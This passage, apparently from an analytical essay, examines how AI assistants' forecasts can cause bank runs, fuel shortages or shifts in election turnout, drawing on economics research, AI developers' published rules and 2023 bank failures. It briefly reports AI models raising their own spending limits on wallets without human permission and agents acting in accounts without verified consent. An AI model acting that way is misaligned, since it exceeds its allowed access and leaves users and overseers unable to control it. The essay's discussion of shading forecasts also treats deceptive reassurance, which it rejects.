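The harm comes from drivers buying an extra 25 litres, not from their knowing that petrol is short. The assistant could therefore say, "The station will probably run dry this afternoon. If you go this morning, your usual 15 litres should last until the next delivery." If drivers follow this advice, total demand stays at 10,625 litres and the shortage doesn't grow, although those who asked are less likely to miss out. Some will fill up regardless, so the assistant would have to estimate how many.

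A truthful answer seems right here even if some do. The driver asked a direct question, and a shortage would mean only an inconvenient trip to another station. But the assistant has less reason to volunteer the warning. If it sent an alert to all 500 customers, it would cause most of the shortage itself. The station can solve the problem more easily than any forecaster can. If it limits every sale to 20 litres, 500 customers can take at most 10,000 litres, so there is enough for everyone.

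### Shading the truth

For the bank that may be insolvent, it is tempting to say the chance of a run is 10%, even though it would then be 26%. A run would do far more damage than a 16-point error, and if the reassurance works, nobody may ever notice the error. Doctors who soften a prognosis sometimes reason the same way.

The argument is strongest for a single lie that nobody will discover. But an assistant gives the same kind of answer repeatedly, so we have to judge the practice as a whole. Suppose it gets questions about 100 banks, of which 90 have a 2% chance of a run and 10 have a 40% chance, and it calls all of them "low risk". A user who knows about the practice can infer only the average risk of 5.8%. That makes the 90 safer banks look almost three times as risky as they are, so the practice harms them to protect the other ten.

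Users can learn that the assistant is reassuring them instead of reporting its forecast, even if they never see its instructions. After a few banks it called "low risk" fail, they will give the phrase less weight, and the assistant then can't calm the depositors of a bank whose chance of failure really is 2%. The loss of trust may spread to other subjects, because a user who has caught the assistant doing this with banks has less reason to believe it about epidemics.

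Shading every forecast in the same way wouldn't help for long either, because the benefit depends on some users not knowing about it. If the assistant always reported half the risk it estimated, users who found out could double the number to recover the original estimate, while the others would go on underestimating the danger.

Shading a forecast stops working once people know about it, whereas choosing the calmest of several accurate forecasts works just as well when everyone knows. This is a problem for any developer that publishes its rules. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI commits to being transparent with people about the important rules behind its models' behaviour. Keeping a rule to shade forecasts secret would break that commitment, and publishing the rule would make it fail.

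### What a refusal reveals

When the only accurate forecast is destructive, an assistant shouldn't give a false one, but it can decline to answer. Of the four rules, only the refusal rule directly addresses this case. If the assistant declines only when the news is bad, though, people will learn to treat a refusal as bad news.

An assistant that withholds only some predictions also tends to reveal what it is withholding. Suppose it covers five banks whose chances of failing this year are 2%, 12%, 25%, 40% and 60%, and it declines to answer whenever the chance is above 10%. Users who know this can infer that the four unanswered banks average 34%. The bank at 12% would be better off if the assistant gave its estimate, so an assistant designed to limit harm starts answering questions about that bank too. The remaining three average 42%, and now the bank at 25% would be better off with an answer.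 This continues until the assistant declines only for the bank at 60%, and anyone who knows the pattern can tell that this bank is the most likely to fail. Regulators face the same problem when they decide which stress-test results to publish.

Under the refusal rule, an assistant declines to forecast when the stakes and the effect are both large. A forecast usually affects a fragile bank more than a solid one, so these refusals reveal which banks are fragile. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a forecasting system only where there is a single, desirable self-consistent forecast. If an assistant applied that test to each bank separately, users could infer from each refusal that the bank had failed it.

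A refusal rule must not depend on the answer or on anything closely related to it. The developer can define the rule by the type of question, such as whether a named bank will fail in the next month, and apply it to every bank in good times and bad. Countries that ban publishing polls just before an election do something similar, because the ban applies whoever is ahead.

Several details can still give the answer away:

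- **Timing.** If the assistant answered on Monday and declines on Tuesday, users will assume that something happened in between. The rule has to be in place before the crisis.
- **Wording.** A longer or more sympathetic refusal for a troubled bank works like a forecast, so the text should be the same for every bank.
- **Indirect questions.** If the assistant won't say whether a bank is safe but will recommend where to keep savings, users can ask for the recommendation.

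A broad rule also denies many people a useful answer. Customers of the bank at 2% miss out on accurate reassurance, and some will turn to a worse source. A narrower rule withholds less but makes each refusal more revealing. The refusal rule therefore suits a few types of question where a wrong or alarming answer can do severe damage within days, and it would be excessive for the petrol station.

The assistant can also decline to forecast without ending the conversation. It can explain why it doesn't predict the failure of named banks, describe how deposit insurance works, and point to the bank's published accounts. If it responds this way about every bank, its response doesn't hint at whether a particular one is likely to fail.

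### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec applies to three of the four rules. It tells models not to mislead users by default, and it counts as lying both making intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding of the truth, which rules out shading. It also bars a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, including by concealing facts or emphasising them selectively, which limits the best-outcome rule.

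Refusals are harder to judge. OpenAI lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible form of steering, and it wants people to have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. The Spec tells models not to avoid a topic *solely* because it is sensitive or controversial, whereas a fixed refusal to predict bank failures exists because the forecast could cause the failure. The refusal therefore seems compatible with the Spec, although a depositor could fairly reply that a bank's safety is the kind of critical information OpenAI wants people to have.

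None of these passages mentions forecasts that change their own outcomes. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five core values in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), which describes the new version, mentions no rule for such forecasts either. Three of the values apply to them directly. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For the bank that may be insolvent, minimising harm is a reason to stay silent, and the other two values are reasons to speak.

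According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the change is partly meant to help models "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A forecast that changes its own outcome is one of those situations. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, a model would get little help with the bank example.

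Mowshowitz also quotes a passage that counts against steering, in which OpenAI warns about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". OpenAI says the model should instead raise consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. When a model makes forecasts, this favours giving people a separate one for each way they might respond over silently choosing the one that will produce the best response. The passage doesn't clearly forbid choosing the calmest of several accurate forecasts under a published rule, since that choice isn't private.

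Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is its counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. The constitution bars Claude from telling even white lies, which also rules out shading a prediction. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best policy for answering all of them. It warns that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. This is close to judging an answer policy. Anthropic recommends the exercise mainly for weighing possible misuse, but Claude could also use it to see that advice to fill up, though harmless when given to one driver, empties the station when hundreds receive it.

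Models may also fail to follow written rules. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A developer that adopts a rule for these forecasts would have to test whether its models follow it, for example by checking that they decline in the same words when asked about strong banks and weak ones.

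The October 2026 update also expands OpenAI's guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, which could cover the drivers who find the station empty. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved that principle from the level that nobody can override to one that users can explicitly override. He reports that, according to an AI model he consulted, this would change little in practice. It makes sense to let users decide about side effects on their own files, but the asker shouldn't be able to waive the protection for the drivers, who take no part in the conversation.

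## Answering questions about whether a bank will fail

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) why a run like the one on Merton's Last National can ruin a bank that could otherwise have paid everyone in full. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money for years. If too many customers want their money at once, the bank has to sell its loans for less than it would have collected by keeping them.

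### Why calm and panic both sustain themselves

Suppose 100 depositors have each deposited 1 in a bank whose assets would sell for 80 now or 120 next year. Anyone who withdraws today gets 1 until the money runs out, and those who wait share whatever is left next year. If w people withdraw, each person who waits gets (120 − 1.5w) / (100 − w).

| Depositors who withdraw | Share of assets sold today | Value left next year | Each person who waits gets |
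|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 120 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 25% | 90 | 1.13 |
| 40 | 50% | 60 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 75% | 30 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Waiting pays at least as well as withdrawing as long as no more than 40 people withdraw. A depositor who expects the others to stay calm should wait, and one who expects them to panic should join the queue. If everyone panics, the first 80 in the queue get their money and the last 20 get nothing. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, which is why either a calm forecast or an alarming one would be accurate for the bank in the earlier example.

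A forecast that a bank will fail changes how many withdrawals each depositor expects, but it doesn't affect the bank's loans. The forecast does damage when each depositor expects more than 40 withdrawals.

Diamond and Dybvig's remedy was deposit insurance. If the government guarantees each depositor 1, nobody loses by waiting, so nobody needs to run and the guarantee may never cost anything. Partial insurance can be enough. If 70 of the 100 depositors are insured and stay, at most 30 can run, and waiting still pays 1.07. If only 50 are insured and the other 50 all withdraw, 45 is left for the 50 who stayed, so any uninsured depositor who expects this should run too. An assistant estimating its effect on a bank should therefore give more weight to how much uninsured money the customers who ask hold than to how many of them ask.

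Sanneh (2026), in *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks*, reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysed more than 3,000 runs and found that weak finances predicted which ones ended in failure better than pure panic did. This suggests that panic is not an accident that might strike any bank, as the model can make it seem. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner showed in a 2005 model how panic and weakness can work together. Each depositor has slightly different information about the bank, and a run starts only if the bank's assets are worse than some threshold. Some of the banks below that threshold would still have survived if everyone had waited. On this account, an assistant's false alarm is unlikely to destroy a strong bank, and the assistant's answers matter most for banks that are weak but could still recover.

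### Why a forecast everyone hears counts for more

Depositors care about the bank's loans and also about what other depositors will do. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that this gives public information extra influence. In their model, people combine private information with a public signal, and each wants to act in a way that fits the facts and also matches what others do. The weight they give the public signal is

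α / (α + (1 − r)β)

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private information, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. If r is 0, the public signal gets exactly the weight its accuracy deserves. As r rises it gets more, because each person knows that the others have heard it too.

Suppose a customer's own evidence points to a 10% chance of a run, a public forecast says 40%, and the two are equally accurate. Based on accuracy alone, the customer should estimate 25%. When r is 0.5, the forecast gets two-thirds of the weight and the customer acts as if the chance were 30%. When r is 0.8, the forecast gets five-sixths of the weight and the figure rises to 35%. Any error in the forecast shifts the customer's figure by the same fraction of that error.

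Morris and Shin concluded that public information can sometimes do more harm than good. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this requires unusual conditions. In their model, more accurate public information does harm only if people's private information is more than eight times as precise as the public information, and few depositors know that much about their bank. But the model leaves out the damage a run does, so we can't use it to determine whether publishing a forecast about a fragile bank is wise.

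An assistant's private reply can act as a public signal if the user guesses that other customers got the same answer, and a screenshot can make it fully public within minutes. If the assistant adds that "many customers are asking about this bank today", it also tells the user what other depositors are thinking, which may alarm the user more than anything in the bank's accounts.

### How information set off the runs of 2023

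Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, shows how quickly a bank can fail. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Regulators closed it on 10 March, after customers had withdrawn $42 billion in a single day. Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure* gives the same figure. Most of the $100 billion that the newsletter Fintech Takes says was withdrawn in two days never left the bank. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank expected customers to withdraw about $100 billion more on the day it closed.

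The announcement was true, and the weakness behind it was already public. The bank's accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire capital. Most depositors did nothing about this until the announcement, when each could assume that the others were worried too. That fits Morris and Shin's account, though the announcement also contained new information, and another bank, Silvergate, said on the same day that it would close.

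PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* attributes Silicon Valley Bank's collapse to interest-rate risk, pressure on its cash and the concentration of its depositors. About 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many customers knew one another. Signature Bank failed two days later. First Republic lost more than $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter and failed on 1 May.

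In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Anthony Cookson and colleagues tried to measure Twitter's role in the run. They compared how much people had tweeted about each listed US bank before the run with how its share price changed during it. Banks that had drawn more tweets lost more value, even after the researchers accounted for bond losses and uninsured deposits, and the effect was larger for banks that were weak on those measures. During the run, share prices fell just after negative tweets, especially those from members of the startup community, who were likely to be depositors.

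Measuring attention before the run rules out the simplest objection, that people tweeted about banks because the banks were already collapsing. But much-discussed banks may still have had unusually nervous customers, and share prices measure deposits only indirectly.

#### Rumours written by AI, and depositors played by AI

In 2025, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, two British organisations that study disinformation, used AI to write false posts suggesting that a bank's customers couldn't access their money. They showed samples to British bank customers. About a third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money, and another 27% said "somewhat likely". The organisations estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift as much as £1 million of deposits. That estimate deserves a lot of scepticism because it assumes people would do what they said in the survey.

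Other researchers use language models in place of the depositors. *Bank Run, Interrupted* assigns demographic traits to a representative population of simulated people, shows them a viral panic post and randomises what their bank tells them. It then feeds their estimated chances of withdrawing into a model of how a run spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, focus more on the bank. Their simulated banks use up their cash first, then sell assets at a discount, and can process only a limited number of withdrawals at a time.

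Such simulations let researchers study panics that would be unethical to start. *Bank Run, Interrupted* also checks its model's responses against human benchmarks, which a simple role-play would not do. But simulated depositors have no real money at stake, so the results are better for comparing messages than for predicting how much money depositors would withdraw.

### From answering to acting

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can make payments for its users. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo fell by more than 3% within days. Investors worried that Muse would find people cheaper providers. *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, from the investment firm Apollo, suggests that agents could soon move household cash from accounts paying 0.1% into accounts paying between 3.3% and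 5.0%. On $10,000, that would raise annual interest from $10 to between $330 and $500.

Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, agrees that banks can no longer rely on customers' inertia, and cites McKinsey's estimate that $65 billion of banks' interest income on deposits is at risk. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Apollo's idea may be premature but "not that premature".

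A saver who moves money for a better rate gains the same extra interest whether or not anyone else moves. There is no need to be first, so this isn't a run in Diamond and Dybvig's sense. The risk of a run arises when agents also watch for signs that a bank is in trouble. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) predicted tools that would move deposits automatically according to how safe each bank seemed, and said runs might become much more frequent.

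In *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech on 16 November, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) gave the same warning more urgently. Customers used to have to make each transfer themselves, but agents could spot "yield differentials or stability signals" and move the money at once (quoted in Charles, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, 2026). A run might then be over in minutes, before the bank or its regulator could respond. Barr also worried that traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data might all react to news in the same way (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

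The same could happen with deposits. Suppose 45 of the 100 depositors in the earlier example use agents that withdraw if the forecast chance of failure is above 20%. Raising the forecast from 19% to 21% would make all 45 withdraw, which exceeds the limit of 40 and gives everyone else a reason to withdraw too. If the agents' thresholds were instead spread evenly between 5% and 95%, a forecast of 21% would make only eight of them withdraw.

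Not everyone expects AI agents to cause bank runs soon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives two obstacles: technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Banks have since added to the hurdles. In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would limit agents' access to client accounts because "you don't want rogue agents", and Citigroup and Bank of America also imposed restrictions. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders say that banks' fraud and identity checks weren't built for software acting as the customer, which gives banks a reason to keep agents out.

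These obstacles may not last. Barr said major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the banks couldn't verify that the customer had consented. He called for strict authentication, consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. But those limits have to be enforceable. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on one company's cryptocurrency wallets without human permission.

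Inertia is also only partly reassuring, because it mostly describes households, whose deposits are usually insured and who therefore have little to gain from joining a run. Companies owned most of the money withdrawn from Silicon Valley Bank, and Mukherjee expects software firms to offer agents that manage companies' cash. The experts are probably right that Muse won't drain banks of deposits in the near future. Barr's scenario is more plausible for business accounts, which have large balances, attentive owners and much uninsured money.

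Developers could reduce the danger by deciding in advance what agents should assume about one another. In the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), language models play investors who must decide whether to pull out their money. When the investment is very strong or very weak, the models tend to agree about what the others will do. In between, they could reasonably expect the others to stay or to leave, the prompt gives no basis for choosing, and their decisions become unpredictable. Developers could supply that basis with an instruction such as "assume that others will wait unless the bank's published accounts show serious losses". An agent could follow this rule for insured money without putting its user at risk. If the money is uninsured, the user would bear some risk for the sake of the other depositors, and may not have agreed to that.

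### What supervisors disclose about weak banks

Bank supervisors have had to decide what to tell depositors for much longer than AI developers have, and they withhold a lot. American supervisors grade every bank from 1 to 5 and keep the grades confidential. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, publishes the number of "problem banks" each quarter without naming them. The Federal Reserve lends to banks short of cash through its discount window, and it waits about two years before naming the borrowers because depositors might take a loan as a sign of trouble.

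Stress tests are the main exception. Supervisors estimate how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe recession, and often publish the results by name. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors announced that ten of the 19 largest banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Stavros Peristiani and colleagues found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short before the announcement, but not by how much. Share prices fell for banks whose shortfall was larger than expected. There was no run, and the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that the banks couldn't raise themselves.

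European stress tests have given false reassurance. Only seven of 91 banks failed the July 2010 test. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the July 2011 test but needed a bailout that October.

#### When silence protects banks and when it doesn't

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, 2018) explains why a regulator might publish some results and withhold others. Suppose, for example, that depositors leave any bank they believe has more than a 10% chance of failing. Nine banks have a 3% chance of failing and a tenth has a 40% chance. If the regulator publishes nothing, depositors can't tell which bank is weak, so they assume each has the average risk of 6.7% and keep their money where it is. Publishing the results would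 start a run on the weak bank.

Now suppose three of the ten have a 40% chance. The average is 14.1%, so silence leads to runs on all ten, and publishing everything saves the seven strong banks. The regulator could also save one weak bank by listing it as approved with the seven, since that list would average 7.6%. Adding a second weak bank would raise the average to 11.2% and lead to runs on every bank on the list.

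That extra bank survives at its depositors' risk, since they would have withdrawn their money if they had known which bank it was. So an assistant that repeats an official "pass" should say who gave it and when, and should not treat it as proof that the bank is safe.

Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon argue in *Runs versus Lemons* (2017) that a government can risk revealing more about banks if it has the funds to support those that turn out to be weak. This helps explain why the American stress test of 2009 went better than the European ones. An assistant can't lend to a bank or guarantee its deposits, so it is like a government with no funds. It also lacks supervisors' confidential data. Both are reasons for it to report published results and leave new judgments about named banks to others.

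#### Laws against false rumours

Some places punish people who spread false stories about banks. In Texas it is a felony to knowingly circulate an untrue statement that is derogatory to a bank's financial condition. In June 2014 Bulgarian police arrested several people on suspicion of spreading such rumours, after customers of First Investment Bank withdrew 800 million leva, over $500 million, in a day. That bank survived. But another Bulgarian bank, Corporate Commercial Bank, had closed after a run a week earlier, and it really was insolvent. A law that frightened people out of discussing weak banks would have kept its customers from learning that it was insolvent.

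The Texas law requires the speaker to know that the statement is untrue. It wouldn't cover an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong, or an accurate one that causes a run. Developers therefore can't look to such laws for guidance in most cases where an assistant might start a run.

### "Is my money safe at this bank?"

People who ask whether their bank will fail usually want to know whether they could lose money, which is a different question. An assistant might reply, "There is about a 4% chance that your bank will fail this year." A saver with an insured account could read that as a 4% chance of losing her savings, when the real chance is close to zero. A company with a large balance would not learn how much it stood to lose. If thousands of customers got the same reply, it might also change the bank's chance of failing.

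The opposite mistake is to answer, "Your money is safe, because banks are closely regulated." The insured saver's money is safe because of the insurance, not the regulation, and the company's money may not be safe. Empty reassurance can also alarm people. On 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive asked clients to "stay calm", and they withdrew $42 billion that day.

A better answer starts with the asker's own money. In the United States the standard insurance limit is $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per type of ownership, so a joint account has separate cover from an individual one. Suppose the saver has $18,000 in an ordinary savings account. The assistant could reply:

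> "If your bank is FDIC-insured, your whole $18,000 is covered, and you would normally get it back within a few days if the bank failed. You can check the bank's name on the FDIC's website. You'll also want to confirm that the account is with the bank itself and isn't an investment. I don't predict whether particular banks will fail, but you don't need a prediction with this balance."

Checking where the money is held matters because deposit insurance covers only the failure of a bank. When Synapse, a company that connected financial apps to banks, collapsed in 2024, no bank had failed, but more than 100,000 people lost access to their savings because nobody could establish which bank held whose money.

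For a company with $1.4 million in one account, about $1.15 million is above the limit. What would happen to that money is uncertain. In 2023 the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including the uninsured. When the First National Bank of Lindsay, a small bank in Oklahoma, failed in October 2024, the FDIC initially gave uninsured depositors access to only half of the money above the limit. The assistant should also give the latest public facts with their dates, which for an imaginary bank might look like this:

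> "If the bank failed, insurance would normally cover $250,000 of your $1.4 million. The other $1.15 million would depend on a rescue or on how much the bank's assets sold for, and you might wait months for some of it. The bank's accounts for 30 September show a profit and capital above the legal minimum, but they are two months old, and supervisors' ratings are confidential. I don't predict whether particular banks will fail. Whichever bank you use, it is sensible to keep the money for your next payroll at another bank and to ask about insuring the rest through a reciprocal deposit network."

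None of this advice depends on a forecast. Even if the bank had only a 2% chance of failing and the company would then lose 30% of its uninsured money, the expected loss would be $6,900, not counting the trouble of missing a payroll. An assistant can therefore give companies at every bank the same advice, changing only the accounts and dates. The developer should decide in advance which facts the assistant reports.

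A reciprocal deposit network also avoids most of the conflict between the company and the bank's other depositors. It splits a large balance into insured pieces at many banks, and those banks send back the same amount of their own customers' money. The company's full balance is insured, and its bank keeps the same amount of deposits. Setting this up takes time, so it is little use once a run has started, but it can make a run less likely. In the example with 50 uninsured depositors out of 100, if the network insured 20 of them, only 30 would remain uninsured, and waiting would be the better choice even if all 30 withdrew.

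## Answering questions about who will win an election

It is often unclear which candidate an election forecast helps. Unlike an alarming forecast about a bank, which only pushes depositors to withdraw their money, it can influence voters in several directions at once, and some of the effects cancel out.

### How a forecast can move votes

Some voters like to back a winner, so a forecast that one candidate will probably win brings that candidate extra votes. Political scientists call this self-fulfilling reaction the bandwagon effect. Other voters feel sorry for the underdog and switch to that candidate, which makes the forecast self-defeating. Simon's 1954 proof that an election forecast can stay correct after voters react to it allowed for both effects. With three or more candidates, a forecast can also persuade supporters of the one in third place to choose between the top two.

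A forecast can also change who votes at all. In a standard model from 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed that a person votes if

P × B + D > C

where P is the chance, as the voter sees it, of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of their side winning, D is their sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting, such as an hour in a queue. A forecast of an easy win lowers P for everyone. The leader's supporters may stay home because they think they have won, and the other side's because they think they have lost. The result changes only if one side stays home more than the other.

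Finally, forecasts can change an election by influencing donors, campaigns and officials. Donors prefer races that look winnable, and campaigns move staff and advertising out of states that look safe. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) gives two examples from 2016, when most forecasters expected Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump. James Comey, the FBI director, said that because he was certain Clinton would win, he felt a duty to tell Congress he was reopening the inquiry into her emails. Confidence that she would win was also reportedly one reason for the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. As with the Ebola projection, a forecast's influence on a few powerful people may matter more than the size of its audience.

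### An 87% chance sounds like a landslide

Forecasters can describe the same race by a candidate's expected vote share or chance of winning. Small leads in vote share correspond to high chances of winning. In a survey of 4,151 Americans, Westwood and colleagues tested how people interpret the two formats. Everyone read about an imaginary Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views. One group saw A's projected vote share, which the researchers set at random between 45% and 55%. Another saw the corresponding chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and a third saw both.

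| What people read | Vote share they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of winning" | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read the vote share thought a fairly safe race was nearly a toss-up, and people who read the chance of winning expected a landslide. This was partly because some people confused the two numbers. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave nearly the same number as their estimate of the vote share. Only 2.1% of people who saw both figures did so, which is a good reason for an assistant to give both. Giving both doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who saw both still expected a more decisive win than those who saw only the vote share.

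The two formats weren't strictly equivalent. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points, and a 55% share with a margin that small would make A almost certain to win. An 87% chance of winning implies a margin of error about twice that size or more. However, showing the margin didn't change people's answers, so this mismatch probably didn't cause the gap between the groups.

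### Paying a dollar to vote

About 93% of survey respondents said they would vote, whichever format they saw. Saying so costs nothing, so the researchers also ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned each person to one of two teams for five rounds. A player could pay $1 to vote, which raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

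Players voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 5.1%) when the chance was 20 points above 50%, and by 6.9% when it was 40 points above. The projected vote share had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

A player who cared only about money should have voted only if their vote had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the round, since winning instead of losing was worth $4. Few players can have reasoned that way. In a follow-up, Westwood and colleagues told players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to about 512 members, and group size made no difference, even though a single vote is much less likely to decide the round in a larger group. Players seem to have considered only whether either side could still win. That makes it more plausible that the result applies to real elections, where a single vote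 almost never decides the outcome. But real voters also feel a duty to vote, hear from campaigns and friends, and have usually decided whether to vote long before they see a forecast.

#### The dispute

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote publicly that none of the study's evidence supported its claims and that nobody should have published it. His main objection was that people who were shown a candidate's chance of winning were underconfident, while the theory depended on them being overconfident.

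He was right about the chance of winning, which people who read "87%" put at only 69.9%. But the same people overestimated the vote share by almost ten points, and they were more confident on both measures than people who had read the vote share. For turnout, it matters less whether readers' beliefs are too high or too low than whether one format makes the race seem more settled than the other. Reading the chance of winning made the race seem more settled than reading the vote share did.

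Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found the same misreading, but not the effect on voting. When they pooled four studies with 854 people, the format did not significantly change whether people intended to vote (p = .13, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time). Westwood's team replied that intentions are a poor test because nearly everyone says they will vote, and that the effect appears once voting has a cost.

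Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, concluded that the two teams agreed about how people misread forecasts, and that Urminsky and Shen's result on voting was too noisy to learn much from. He is generally suspicious of claims that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, but he noted that a small effect could be enough to swing a close election. He said he didn't know whether forecasts could do so. The game is good evidence that seeing a chance of winning can discourage people from paying a small cost to vote, but much weaker evidence about how many real voters stay home because of it.

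### Evidence from real elections

The largest measured effect comes from France, where some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had already shown who was winning. A reform later moved their voting earlier. In a 2015 study, Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared turnout before and after the change and estimated that knowing the exit polls had cut turnout by about 12 percentage points. They also found that the people who still voted were more likely to support the winner. Exit polls leave little doubt about the result, so this effect is closer to an upper limit for an ordinary forecast than a typical value.

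Weaker information about a race has smaller effects on turnout. American television networks used to announce a winner while people on the West Coast were still voting, and studies generally found that these early announcements reduced turnout by a small but meaningful amount. In field experiments, telephoning people to say that a race was close made them more likely to vote, while postcards with similar messages had no detectable effect, perhaps because many people never read them. An assistant's answer is more like the telephone call, because the user asked for it and will probably read it.

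In surveys from 1952 to 2016, Americans who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race, even after Westwood and colleagues adjusted for past voting and the actual margin. This is only a correlation, which could arise because people who take little interest in politics both misjudge the race and stay home.

Traders react to forecasts too. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts in its live forecast and put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Financial experts doubted that this was noise, because little else was happening at the time. Some traders may have misread the same partial counts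 themselves, so it is uncertain how much of the movement the forecast caused. But a mistake in a forecast can affect market prices within minutes, and an assistant might then treat those prices as independent confirmation of the forecast.

### What a 3.4% drop would do to a close race

Suppose the polls point to a result of 510,000 votes to 490,000, and forecasters give the leader a 70% chance of winning. That is 20 points above even odds, so assume, as in the game, that people who hear the forecast vote 3.4% less.

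| Supporters who hear the forecast and react | Votes the leader loses | Votes the other side loses | Fall in the lead | Leader's actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on each side | 5,202 | 4,998 | 204 | 70% |
| 30% of the leader's, 15% of the other's | 5,202 | 2,499 | 2,703 | 68% |
| 30% of the leader's, none of the other's | 5,202 | 0 | 5,202 | 65% |

When both sides react equally, more than 10,000 people don't vote because of the forecast, but the result hardly changes. When only the leader's side reacts, the lead falls by about a quarter, and the forecast ends up five points too high. The self-consistent forecast in that case, meaning the one that stays accurate after people react to it, is about 66%.

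The game's results support the first row more than the last, because the researchers found no sign that leading and trailing teams reacted differently. They base their argument that forecasts hurt Clinton mainly on who saw the forecasts. In 2016 every major site that published chances of winning had a left-leaning audience, and in the survey a forecast raised people's certainty most when their own candidate was ahead. So the political balance of an assistant's users matters as much as their number.

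These figures could be too low. The 3.4% appears to be a percentage-point drop among all players, including those who wouldn't have voted anyway. If only 60% of eligible people normally vote, a drop of 3.4 points removes 5.7% of the voters who hear the forecast, and the leader loses about 8,700 votes instead of 5,200.

Even so, the leader wins in every row. Urminsky argues that this is typical. In a close race the forecast stays near 50%, so it discourages few people. In a lopsided race it may discourage many, but the lead is too big for that to matter. His argument works as long as the forecast is roughly right about how close the race is. In 2016 forecasters gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2% and Wisconsin by 0.8%. In a race of a million votes, a 0.2% margin is 2,000 votes, fewer than the leader loses in the last two rows. Confident forecasts about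 races that turn out to be very close are therefore the most likely to change a result.

### Forecasts and markets in November 2026

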